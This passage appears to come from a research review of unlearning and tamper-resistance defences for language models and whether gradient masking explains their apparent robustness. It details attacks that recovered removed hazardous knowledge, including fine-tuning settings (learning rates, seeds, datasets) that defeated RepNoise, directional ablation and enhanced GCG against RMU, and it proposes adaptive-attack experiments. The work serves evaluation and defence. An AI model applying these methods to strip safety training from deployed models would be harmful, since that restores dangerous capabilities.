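Ten short texts were enough to undo RMU, so some researchers have tried to build models on which fine-tuning itself fails. Gradient masking can occur here too, because fine-tuning is also a gradient attack. It repeatedly changes the weights $\theta$ to lower a training loss $\mathcal{L}$, in steps scaled by a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

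A model may resist fine-tuning because its weights hold nothing useful for the forbidden task, or because the gradient at those weights is flat, misleading, or badly scaled for the attacker's learning rate. In the second case, the attack may succeed with a different learning rate, optimiser or starting point.

An attacker can change these settings with almost no effort. If a defence fails after such a change, masking is a likely explanation. If it fails only when the attacker uses much more data or compute, it has increased the resources an attack needs. No defence of published weights can do more than that, because anyone who holds the weights can overwrite them and train a new model.

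### How RepNoise works

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed RepNoise for chat models whose weights are public. The training data pairs each harmful question with a harmful answer and a refusal. The method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

- $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the ordinary training loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful.
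- $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the same loss on harmful answers. The minus sign means that training raises it, making those answers less likely.
- $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ is the distance between the model's activations on harmful answers and random vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

RepNoise applies the last two terms at every layer, whereas RMU steers a single layer. It also adds noise only to the answer, not the question. A suffix can therefore influence the tokens where the noise begins, as with circuit breakers. When Rosati and colleagues ran GCG on 64 harmful requests, RepNoise made the model only slightly less vulnerable, so training activations towards noise is evidently not enough by itself to stop GCG.

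The noise term is meant to remove information about the text from the activations. It would succeed if the activations followed the same random distribution whatever the text said. But the term that Rosati and colleagues compute compares a batch of activations from different texts with a batch of random vectors, so it measures only whether the batch as a whole looks random. A model could satisfy this term while keeping the information in a form its later layers cannot use, much as an encrypted message looks random but can be read with the key. Fine-tuning might then restore access to the information.

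Rosati and colleagues also offer a theorem about the probability that fine-tuning reaches harmful weights. They argue that this probability falls when the loss starts higher and when the gradients along the way are larger. Their derivation drops the random part of training and sets another term to zero. The theorem is weak support for the method, since larger gradients usually speed up gradient descent. It also gives no reason to expect RepNoise to flatten gradients.

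### What RepNoise resists

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before any attack, the original model and the RepNoise model both scored 0.05.

| Starting model | 1,000 samples, learning rate 0.00003 | 10,000 samples, learning rate 0.00003 | 10,000 samples, learning rate 0.00008 |
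|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Random weights | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Most of RepNoise's effect came from its noise term, but the defence also depended on training the early layers. It failed completely when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten or so layers during training, whereas freezing the last dozen had almost no effect.

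The removal of information does not easily explain the bottom row of the table. A model with random weights contains no learned information, yet it learned to produce harmful text far more readily than the RepNoise model did, so something in the RepNoise weights must hinder this kind of training. Rosati and colleagues consider the random model a poor control because it merely mimics its training text, and the classifier may have given mimicry high scores, but the RepNoise model did not learn even to mimic the text.

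The obstacle is specific to harmful text. On five harmless writing tasks, the RepNoise model learned about as well as the original. It also kept its general knowledge, scoring 45% on MMLU, down from 46%. But it became more cautious. The share of questions it fully answered in a set of safe but suspicious-sounding ones fell from 88% to 71%.

Several changes to the attack defeated RepNoise:

| Change | Result | What changed |
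|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.0003, still with 10,000 samples | Harmfulness of 0.74 | A setting |
| A different random seed, at a learning rate of 0.00008 | The attack succeeded | A setting |
| Two passes through the 10,000 samples, at 0.00008 or above | The attack succeeded | The budget |
| 100 questions from another dataset, HEX-PHI | Harmfulness of 0.74 | The data |

The first two failures are what we would expect from gradient masking. The successful learning rate was less than four times the highest one in the main experiments, and the attack needed no extra data or steps. With another seed, RepNoise survived three passes at the learning rate where it had otherwise failed after one or two, so the outcome also depended heavily on chance. Some low scores were misleading as well. At learning rates of 0.00004 and 0.00007, the attacked RepNoise model scored zero, but it had stopped writing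 fluent text.

The successful attacks may have taught the model to write harmful answers from scratch rather than recovering old abilities. The random model had no such abilities to recover, yet it reached similar scores.

The HEX-PHI attack ran for only about 50 steps, compared with about 1,250 for a pass through 10,000 samples. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions raised harmfulness to only 0.06, so RepNoise had apparently protected the model only against texts similar to the defence's training data. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI questions to that data lowered the harmfulness score after the HEX-PHI attack to 0.01.

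### Training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains models against simulated fine-tuning attacks. In each round, an attack fine-tunes the model for a few steps, and TAR then adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. TAR's developers say the safeguards survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

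This procedure rewards gradient masking. TAR can lower its loss by removing what the attacker needs, or by moving the weights to a region where the simulated attacks make little progress. Training the image classifier on one-step attacks rewarded masking in the same way, and the classifier's gradients became a poor guide to the attacks that worked.

Hundreds of steps is far more than it takes to undo RMU, so TAR seems to make attacks require more compute. But we can't tell from the number of steps whether TAR removed what the attacker needs or only caused the attacker's optimiser to get stuck.

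Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and warned against relying on them in their current state. Their co-author Nicholas Carlini had helped to expose gradient masking in image classifiers in 2018.

### Eight methods under the same attacks

Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used each method to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tested the resulting models with five prompt attacks and several attacks on activations and weights. Their fine-tuning attacks used 64 to 400 texts, 1 to 50 steps, and learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.0001.

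The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions for the best version of each method. The last column is a rating of written answers out of 10, on which the original model scored 7.8. RMU+LAT is RMU trained against attacks on its activations, and PB&J removes directions from the activations that matter for the forbidden topic.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights | Quality of writing |
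|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The recovered share was 88% for RepNoise, 70% for RMU and 19% for TAR. But TAR also left the model barely able to write, so Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable. A model damaged this badly may be hard to fine-tune for any purpose. However, damage alone doesn't guarantee resistance, since gradient difference damaged its model about as much but didn't make it resistant to fine-tuning.

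RepNoise failed here against attacks that used at most 400 samples, although Rosati and colleagues had reported resistance to 10,000. The learning rates were also mostly within or close to the range that RepNoise had survived, so a larger budget cannot explain the failure. However, Che and colleagues used a different model and topic, and some of their attacks trained on harmless biology papers, whose representations RepNoise had not turned into noise. The failure therefore looks more like the one on HEX-PHI than like a case of masked gradients.

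One attack, a single gradient step on 64 harmless biology texts, raised the scores of models trained with six of the eight methods by more than 25 points. For those models, the gradient with respect to the weights was useful to the attacker on texts close to the forbidden topic.

The prompt attacks did much worse. The best of them raised RepNoise's score by only one point, although most of the model's knowledge was still in its weights. Three of the five attacks used no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to fully explain the poor results. The searches were also short, with GCG computing between 10 and 50 gradients instead of the standard 500.

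On 64 of 65 models taken from different stages of training, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning may therefore give a rough upper bound on what prompts could recover. If a model resists thorough fine-tuning and still works normally, prompts are unlikely to do better.

### Sealing the gradient on purpose

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, set out to block the weight gradients themselves. They want to stop people from teaching a published model new forbidden knowledge, as well as from recovering what it once knew. Their method, gradient-sealed unlearning, uses the gates in a model's MLP layers. Each gate computes a number $u$ from the activations and passes it through a function called SiLU:

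$$\phi(u) = \frac{u}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this function, which is 0.5 at $u = 0$, about −0.05 at $u = -4$ and about −0.001 at $u = -9$. Pushing $u$ far below zero therefore nearly stops the gate's weights from learning.

The method has three stages.

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on some forbidden texts and record which gates' inputs rise.
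2. Select the gates that rise most. In the detailed experiments, these are 5% of the gates in two or four layers.
3. Discard the copy and train the original model to push the selected gates below a threshold $\tau$ on forbidden text, while suppressing forbidden answers and preserving normal behaviour.

The third stage adds this penalty, averaged over the selected gates and the tokens of the forbidden answers:

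$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ u - \tau)^2\big]$$

If the training works as intended, it produces obfuscated gradients in the narrow sense of Athalye and colleagues, because the masking follows from the design. This raises the question of whether an attacker can get around the masking by changing the optimiser.

A small example from Li, Wang and colleagues suggests how. Suppose a model's output on a forbidden question is $w \times u$, where both numbers are trainable weights, $u$ is positive, and the attacker wants the output to be 1. Two models both start with $w = 0$, so both output zero. The first has $u = 1$ and the second has $u = 0.1$. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the output is

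$$\eta\,u^2$$

The second model therefore learns 100 times less from the same step. But an attacker can cancel the difference by raising the learning rate 100-fold. Adam cancels part of it automatically, because it rescales each gradient entry to offset its size. Its first step moves $w$ by about $\eta$ in both models, so the second model learns only ten times less.

A high learning rate is riskier in real models because it can damage the rest of the model's knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model stays useful. Their formal definition of protection also lets the attacker choose the training objective, optimiser and schedule.

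Their experiments test a much narrower attacker. Every attack fine-tuned all the weights with AdamW, a variant of Adam. For the tests on invented authors, they chose a learning rate for each undefended model and reused it on every defended version. For WMDP, they used 0.000004 throughout. No attack used a gradient-free optimiser or was designed to reopen the sealed gates. An attacker with the weights could, for example, reset the gate weights in the affected layers before training. These choices favour a defence that works by changing the scale of the gradients.

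The WMDP results suggest that the attack was too weak to test any defence. The table gives the biology score of Zephyr-7B after 125 training steps.

| Method | Biology score after the attack |
|---|---|
| No defence | 65.4% |
| NPO | 36.4% |
| RepNoise | 35.7% |
| RMU | 34.8% |
| Gradient-sealed unlearning | 34.1% |

Sealing leads RMU by 0.7 points, less than the standard error of about 1.3. RMU also appears robust here, although Łucki and colleagues had brought the same kind of model back to 62.4% with five samples. An attack that cannot undo RMU is a poor test of sealing. The learning rate is a more likely reason for the attack's failure than lack of data, because it was between 5 and 25 times lower than those of Che and colleagues. Lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, since each run had processed up to 2,000 text segments by that point.

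Results from the tests on invented authors are mixed. The tests measure extraction strength, which is the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts correctly token by token. On the smallest Llama model, the highest extraction strength that an attacker reached while keeping the model useful fell from 50.1% to 27.9% with sealing, compared with 30.5% for the next best defence. On the largest Qwen model, when the attacker trained on different facts from the defender, it was 98.4% with sealing and 98.5% without any defence.

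Measurements of the gates suggest that sealing was only partial. In a small Qwen model, the average slope magnitude at the selected gates fell from 0.40 to 0.31 on the attacker's texts. Only 3.3% of the measured values were below the threshold, and ten passes of fine-tuning reduced this to 0.6%. The attack was weak here as well, raising extraction strength on the undefended model only from 6.0% to 6.9%. Sealing helped slightly, with extraction strength after the attack at 5.4% with sealing and 5.8% without it, but these results come from single runs.

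An attacker with the weights may also be able to avoid using gradients. Directional ablation, which fully restored RMU's biology score, would be a natural test for a model that knew the topic before it was trained to resist fine-tuning.

### Unlearning with a coarser optimiser

Another approach changes how the model unlearns instead of trying to block a particular attack. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept existing unlearning losses and varied only the optimiser. Cruder optimisers often produced unlearning that was harder to reverse.

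The crudest was a zeroth-order optimiser, which never computes a derivative. It shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction $v$, then in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

$$\hat\nabla f(\theta) = \frac{f(\theta + \mu v) - f(\theta - \mu v)}{2\mu}\,v$$

The average of this estimate over many directions is the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss around that point. Minimising the smoothed loss favours weights where the unlearning survives small random changes, whereas ordinary unlearning only requires the loss to be low at one exact setting of the weights.

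Lang and colleagues tested the idea on the Harry Potter books and other material, using gradient difference and NPO. After 100 steps of retraining on forgotten text, the models unlearned with the zeroth-order optimiser leaked the least of it. On WMDP, they fine-tuned RMU and NPO versions of Zephyr-7B on 40 forget-set samples, and the zeroth-order versions were again more robust than those trained with Adam. Since the unlearning loss was the same, RMU's weakness to fine-tuning must depend partly on the optimiser.

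Unlearning with the zeroth-order optimiser alone initially removed less knowledge and did more damage to other abilities. Lang and colleagues therefore alternated it with Adam, which gave strong initial forgetting and better resistance to retraining than Adam alone. But after many passes of retraining on WMDP, the models unlearned with only the zeroth-order optimiser were still the most robust.

A test on invented authors shows how much the optimiser can affect the way a model forgets. The test measured how much a model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. A model that had never been trained on the authors scored 39.9, because some of the wording is easy to guess. NPO with Adam scored 0, so the model had learned to avoid the correct wording rather than simply returning to ignorance. NPO with the zeroth-order optimiser scored 41.7, close to the untrained model's score on these facts.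 That similarity alone doesn't show that the facts were gone, but it fits the finding that they were harder to bring back.

Adam and the zeroth-order optimiser also seem to reach different kinds of solution. Lang and colleagues blended the weights of pairs of unlearned models in varying proportions. Blends of the Adam model with models from simplified gradient methods preserved the forgetting at every proportion, but blends of the Adam and zeroth-order models behaved inconsistently.

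Resistance to retraining could still be a form of gradient masking. If the model stays unlearned across a wide, flat region of the weights, a short attack may not leave that region. Longer retraining tests whether the attack needs more steps, but a test for masking would also vary the learning rate and the optimiser.

Lang and colleagues also rounded the models' weights to four bits, a common way to shrink a model that can accidentally bring back forgotten text. After rounding, models unlearned with the zeroth-order optimiser or the alternating method revealed less of that text than those unlearned with Adam. Masked gradients cannot explain this difference, because the test involves no training. But rounding makes small, untargeted changes, so it is a much weaker attack than one that searches for changes that restore the forgotten knowledge.

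## The evidence checked against the tests for gradient masking

Researchers have run few of the standard tests for gradient masking on noise-based unlearning. The table shows the evidence on RMU and three related methods for each of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed for image classifiers. The last two rows show whether anyone designed an attack specifically for each method, and whether the tests included a control model that never had the knowledge.

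The RepNoise cells refer to fine-tuning, so a larger budget means more training data, and unlimited freedom means the attacker can change any weight. "Untested" means that no experiment described earlier includes the comparison.

| Test | RMU | Circuit breakers | LUNAR | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Untested | Untested | Untested | Absent: a second pass through the data worked where one had failed |
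| Gradient-free or transferred attacks beat gradient-guided ones | Present: targeted misspellings worked where plain GCG failed | Present at first (PAIR beat the embedding attack on Mistral-7B), absent once the attack improved | Untested | Untested |
| Attacks with unlimited freedom still fail | Untested with embeddings | Present at first (15.7% and 9.6% success), absent once the attack improved (100%) | Untested | Present at a learning rate of 0.00003, absent at 0.0003 |
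| Random search works where gradients fail | Untested at equal cost | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| A larger budget does not help | Untested alone: the longer prefix came with a new loss | Untested | Untested | Present at a learning rate of 0.00003: ten times the data barely helped |
| Adaptive attack tried | Present: enhanced GCG and targeted misspellings | Present: new embedding attacks and a new loss for GCG | Present: removing a direction at the edited layer | Absent: only new settings and new data |
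| Control model included | Absent for prompt attacks | Absent: the attacks measured harmful replies, not knowledge | None reported | Present: a model with random weights |

Fourteen of the twenty cells for the warning signs are untested. Five of them are for LUNAR, because its main test attacked the activations and weights. There is some reason to start with attacks of this kind, because *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which applies several attacks to LUNAR and other methods, found retraining much more effective than prompt-based attacks.

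The two signs in the circuit-breaker column correctly indicated that the attack was weak, but they could not show whether the gradients, the target or the scoring made it weak.

### Why the misspellings do not settle the question for RMU

The misspelling search of Łucki and colleagues, which uses no gradients, succeeded against RMU where plain GCG had failed. This is the classic sign of masked gradients, but it is weaker evidence here than it would be for an image classifier. Attacks on image classifiers usually search the same set of images for the same kind of error, whether or not they use gradients. The two attacks on RMU edited different parts of the prompt and used different information.

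GCG received one number per prompt, the loss at the model's output. The misspelling search used a separate score for every token, which showed where the noise began. The noise is also easy to see in a plot by Łucki and colleagues of the activations' two main directions of variation, where a straight line almost perfectly separated hazardous text from harmless text. A search with this much information could beat GCG even if GCG's gradients were perfect.

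*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* allows a closer comparison, since its attacks all put text before the same questions. Enhanced GCG, which uses gradients, beat both scripted conversations, which don't, in 17 of 20 combinations of model, subject and unlearning method. The classic sign of gradient masking, that attacks without gradients do better, was therefore mostly absent. But two of the three exceptions involved RMU models on cybersecurity, with margins under one point. On the biology questions, enhanced GCG led by more than 20 points on five of the eight models trained with other methods, and by at most 5.5 points on the RMU models.

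Gradients therefore helped least against RMU, as expected if RMU masks them. But the differences would also be small if none of the attacks could find a good prompt for some other reason. One of the two cybersecurity exceptions is not evidence, because RMU had reduced that model's MMLU score to 23.0%, which is below chance.

Three measurements would make the RMU column much more informative. Łucki and colleagues report none of them, and the rest of the published work appears to lack them too.

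- A budget curve would show how much knowledge an attack recovers after, say, 100, 500 and 2,500 rounds.
- A random search that scores as many prompts as GCG would show whether the gradient helps at all.
- Token gradients measured on the original and unlearned models would test the vanishing-gradient argument directly.

### Why RepNoise needs a different control

A model can resist fine-tuning because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Change Is Damage* that low relearning alone is not enough to distinguish this from a defence that blocks only the forbidden knowledge, so they also test whether the defended model can learn new tasks.

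Their own method simulates an attack, records the change it makes to the weights, and applies the same change to an undefended reference copy. Training then penalises the defended model for differing from that updated copy on harmless text. If the reference copy were left unchanged, training would also penalise the useful things the model learned from the update.

Across twelve settings, the method improved both resistance to relearning and new-task learning. When Li, Tao and colleagues left the reference copy unchanged, the defended model was about as resistant to relearning, but it learned new tasks less well than before the defence. Two models can therefore look equally robust in a relearning test even if one of them has become worse at learning in general.

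RepNoise does well on this control, since the treated model could still learn harmless writing tasks. That does not rule out gradient masking, because gradients could be badly scaled on harmful text and normal elsewhere. The success of a higher learning rate is better evidence on whether gradients are masked.

### How papers from 2026 test robustness

Researchers have known since 2024 that plain GCG can make noise-based unlearning look better than it is, but some papers still rely on this attack. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) introduces a method that makes a model uncertain about forgotten answers. Training stops increasing the model's uncertainty about a token once it reaches 70% of the maximum. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this is like guessing among roughly 3,800 equally likely tokens.

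The paper tests BLADE against "four black-box attack types" on questions about invented authors: reworded questions, two fixed jailbreak templates, tests of whether a text was in the training data, and GCG suffixes. The GCG attack was not black-box, because it computed its gradients on the unlearned model itself, and a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

The GCG test was small. It used a one-billion-parameter model, 25 questions for each of three forget sets, a single random seed, and 200 rounds to optimise a 20-token suffix. GCG succeeded on 0, 2 and 2 questions against BLADE, and on 4, 3 and 3 against RMU. These differences are too small to rank the two methods. Nobody adapted the attack to BLADE, for instance by moving the added text or changing the loss.

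The GCG test also lacks a control, although the paper includes one elsewhere. A model retrained without the invented authors had an average overlap of 0.38 to 0.41 with the correct answers, because some of the wording is easy to guess. Under GCG, BLADE's overlap was only 0.08 to 0.21, lower than that of the retrained model, which had never seen the facts, even though the attack was optimising for the correct answer. This suggests that BLADE avoids the correct wording and that the attack was too weak to overcome this, so the low overlap is poor evidence that the facts are gone.

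Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten data cut BLADE's combined score for forgetting and usefulness by 69% on average. However, that data contained the answers, so the model may have learned them again.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), also lists GCG among the attacks available to someone with only black-box access. This is true when the suffix is found on another model and then transferred. Only a suffix optimised on the defended model depends on that model's gradients, so readers of a paper that reports only "black-box GCG" cannot apply one of the five tests for gradient masking. The survey asks whether current evaluations certify only that a model suppresses knowledge under non-adaptive tests, and concludes that standard benchmarks cannot certify that the knowledge has been removed.

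Other papers use better attacks. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses retraining, directional ablation and enhanced GCG to test a method for removing toxic behaviour. It uses enhanced GCG because plain GCG reportedly fails against methods like RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) mainly tests retraining, but adds an adaptive attack on the model's representations.

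| Paper | Attacks | Adapted to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| *BLADE* | Reworded questions, jailbreak templates, membership tests, plain GCG, retraining | No |
| *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* | Retraining, directional ablation, enhanced GCG | To unlearning in general |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Retraining, an adaptive attack on representations | Yes |
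| *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* | Enhanced GCG, scripted conversations, worked examples | Reused an attack designed for RMU |

Four papers cannot show how common each practice is. They do show that adaptive attacks have reached the field without becoming standard.

Reusing an adaptive attack can still lead to the wrong conclusion. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* describes RMU's low scores under attack as robust erasure. But Łucki and colleagues had already used directional ablation to recover all the lost biology accuracy from the same Zephyr-7B model, so the attack had missed knowledge that was still in the model.

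The same lesson holds for defences other than unlearning. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted GCG's loss to a jailbreak detector with a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. Their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The published attacks on RMU changed several things at once, so a better experiment would use the same model and budget for every attack. It would also need a control model that never learned the topic, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. A researcher could apply RMU to a filtered model and an unfiltered one, then run every attack on both. Any gain on the filtered model would have to come from hints in the questions or better test-taking.

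The starting point would be plain GCG with its standard budget of 500 rounds and 512 prompts per round. The researcher would then make these changes:

- Position: put the same number of added tokens before the question instead of after it.
- Target: replace the affirmative phrase with a loss that matches the activations of the model before RMU.
- Gradient: choose the shortlist with gradients from the model before RMU, or at random, while still scoring every candidate on the RMU model.

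The researcher should also combine these changes. Two positions, two targets and three ways to choose the shortlist make twelve attacks. The researcher should optimise each attack on a few questions and score it on the rest.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Masked gradients | With the same position and target, random or borrowed shortlists recover more than the RMU model's own gradients |
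| Wrong target | Only attacks that match activations recover much, and the model's own gradients beat random shortlists |
| Wrong position | Only attacks with text before the question recover much, and the model's own gradients beat random shortlists |
| Wrong target and wrong position | Neither change works alone, but the two together do |
| Real robustness | None of the twelve attacks gains more on the RMU model than on the filtered control |

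The last result would be evidence of robustness only against attacks of about this strength. If activation matching helps and random shortlists also beat the model's own gradients under the old target, the first attack used both a poor target and masked gradients.

Each attack should start from several different prefixes, because searches for adversarial prompts against RMU models are unreliable. Łucki and colleagues recovered 51% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy with enhanced GCG, but Dang, Hoang and colleagues recovered only about 11% on a similar model, even with an attack built from cybersecurity texts. Running each attack only once could easily rank the twelve attacks in the wrong order.

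Random and borrowed shortlists can fail even when the RMU model's own gradients are masked, so the researcher should also measure how well the gradient ranks swaps. The researcher can do this by recording each swap's predicted and actual effect on the loss, including some swaps from outside the shortlist. Repeating the measurement on a model trained with DPO to refuse biology questions would show how well the gradient normally ranks swaps.

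A repair test would be even more direct. A researcher could take a prefix that already works on an RMU model, replace one token at random, and check whether GCG can restore it. A 100-token prefix with a vocabulary of 32,000 has 3.2 million possible single-token swaps, so a random search that tried 256,000 of them would find the original token only 8% of the time. GCG should do much better if its gradients are informative. If it did no better, a lack of working prompts could not explain the failure, because one would be a single swap away. Replacing more tokens would show how far from a working prefix the gradients remain useful.

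*Beyond Forgetting* offers a way to test the vanishing-gradient argument of Dang and colleagues. That argument relies on RMU's target being the same for every hazardous token. One method in *Beyond Forgetting* instead adds a fixed vector $u$ to the original activation $h_0(t)$, so the target still depends on the prompt:

$$h_0(t) + c\,u$$

With a random vector, this cut Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%. If GCG failed as badly on this model as on RMU, the constant target would be unlikely to explain the failure.

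Computing time should not be an obstacle. Li and colleagues needed just over seven hours on one A100 to run 2,500 rounds against Yi-34B. At that rate, 500 rounds on a model a fifth of the size would take about 17 minutes. Running twelve attacks separately on each of six questions, from ten starting points each time, would then take roughly 200 GPU-hours per model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used about 450 GPU-hours for the experiments in *BLADE*, though on faster chips.

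### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the evidence on noise-based unlearning comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The main exceptions are two questions put to Yi-34B and a set of misspelled questions transferred to Mixtral. *Beyond Forgetting*, dated November 2026, still ran its main unlearning experiments on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023.

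Much of the evidence on RMU also comes from one published version of Zephyr-7B. This makes the results easier to compare, but a quirk of that training run could affect several studies.

Larger models could be easier or harder to attack. A more capable model might recognise a hazardous topic despite a misspelling or a euphemism, so the noise would start anyway. It might also decode a question hidden in a puzzle, which Zephyr-7B could not do.

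Most of the scores come from multiple-choice questions, which can show that knowledge remains but overstate how much a malicious user would get from the model. For RMU, the main exception is the test with human attackers, who had to obtain written answers.

Tests on invented authors, such as those in *BLADE*, have a different limitation. Deeb and Roger found that facts added by fine-tuning can be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, so a method that resists attack on invented authors may still fail on hazardous biology that the model learned from thousands of documents.
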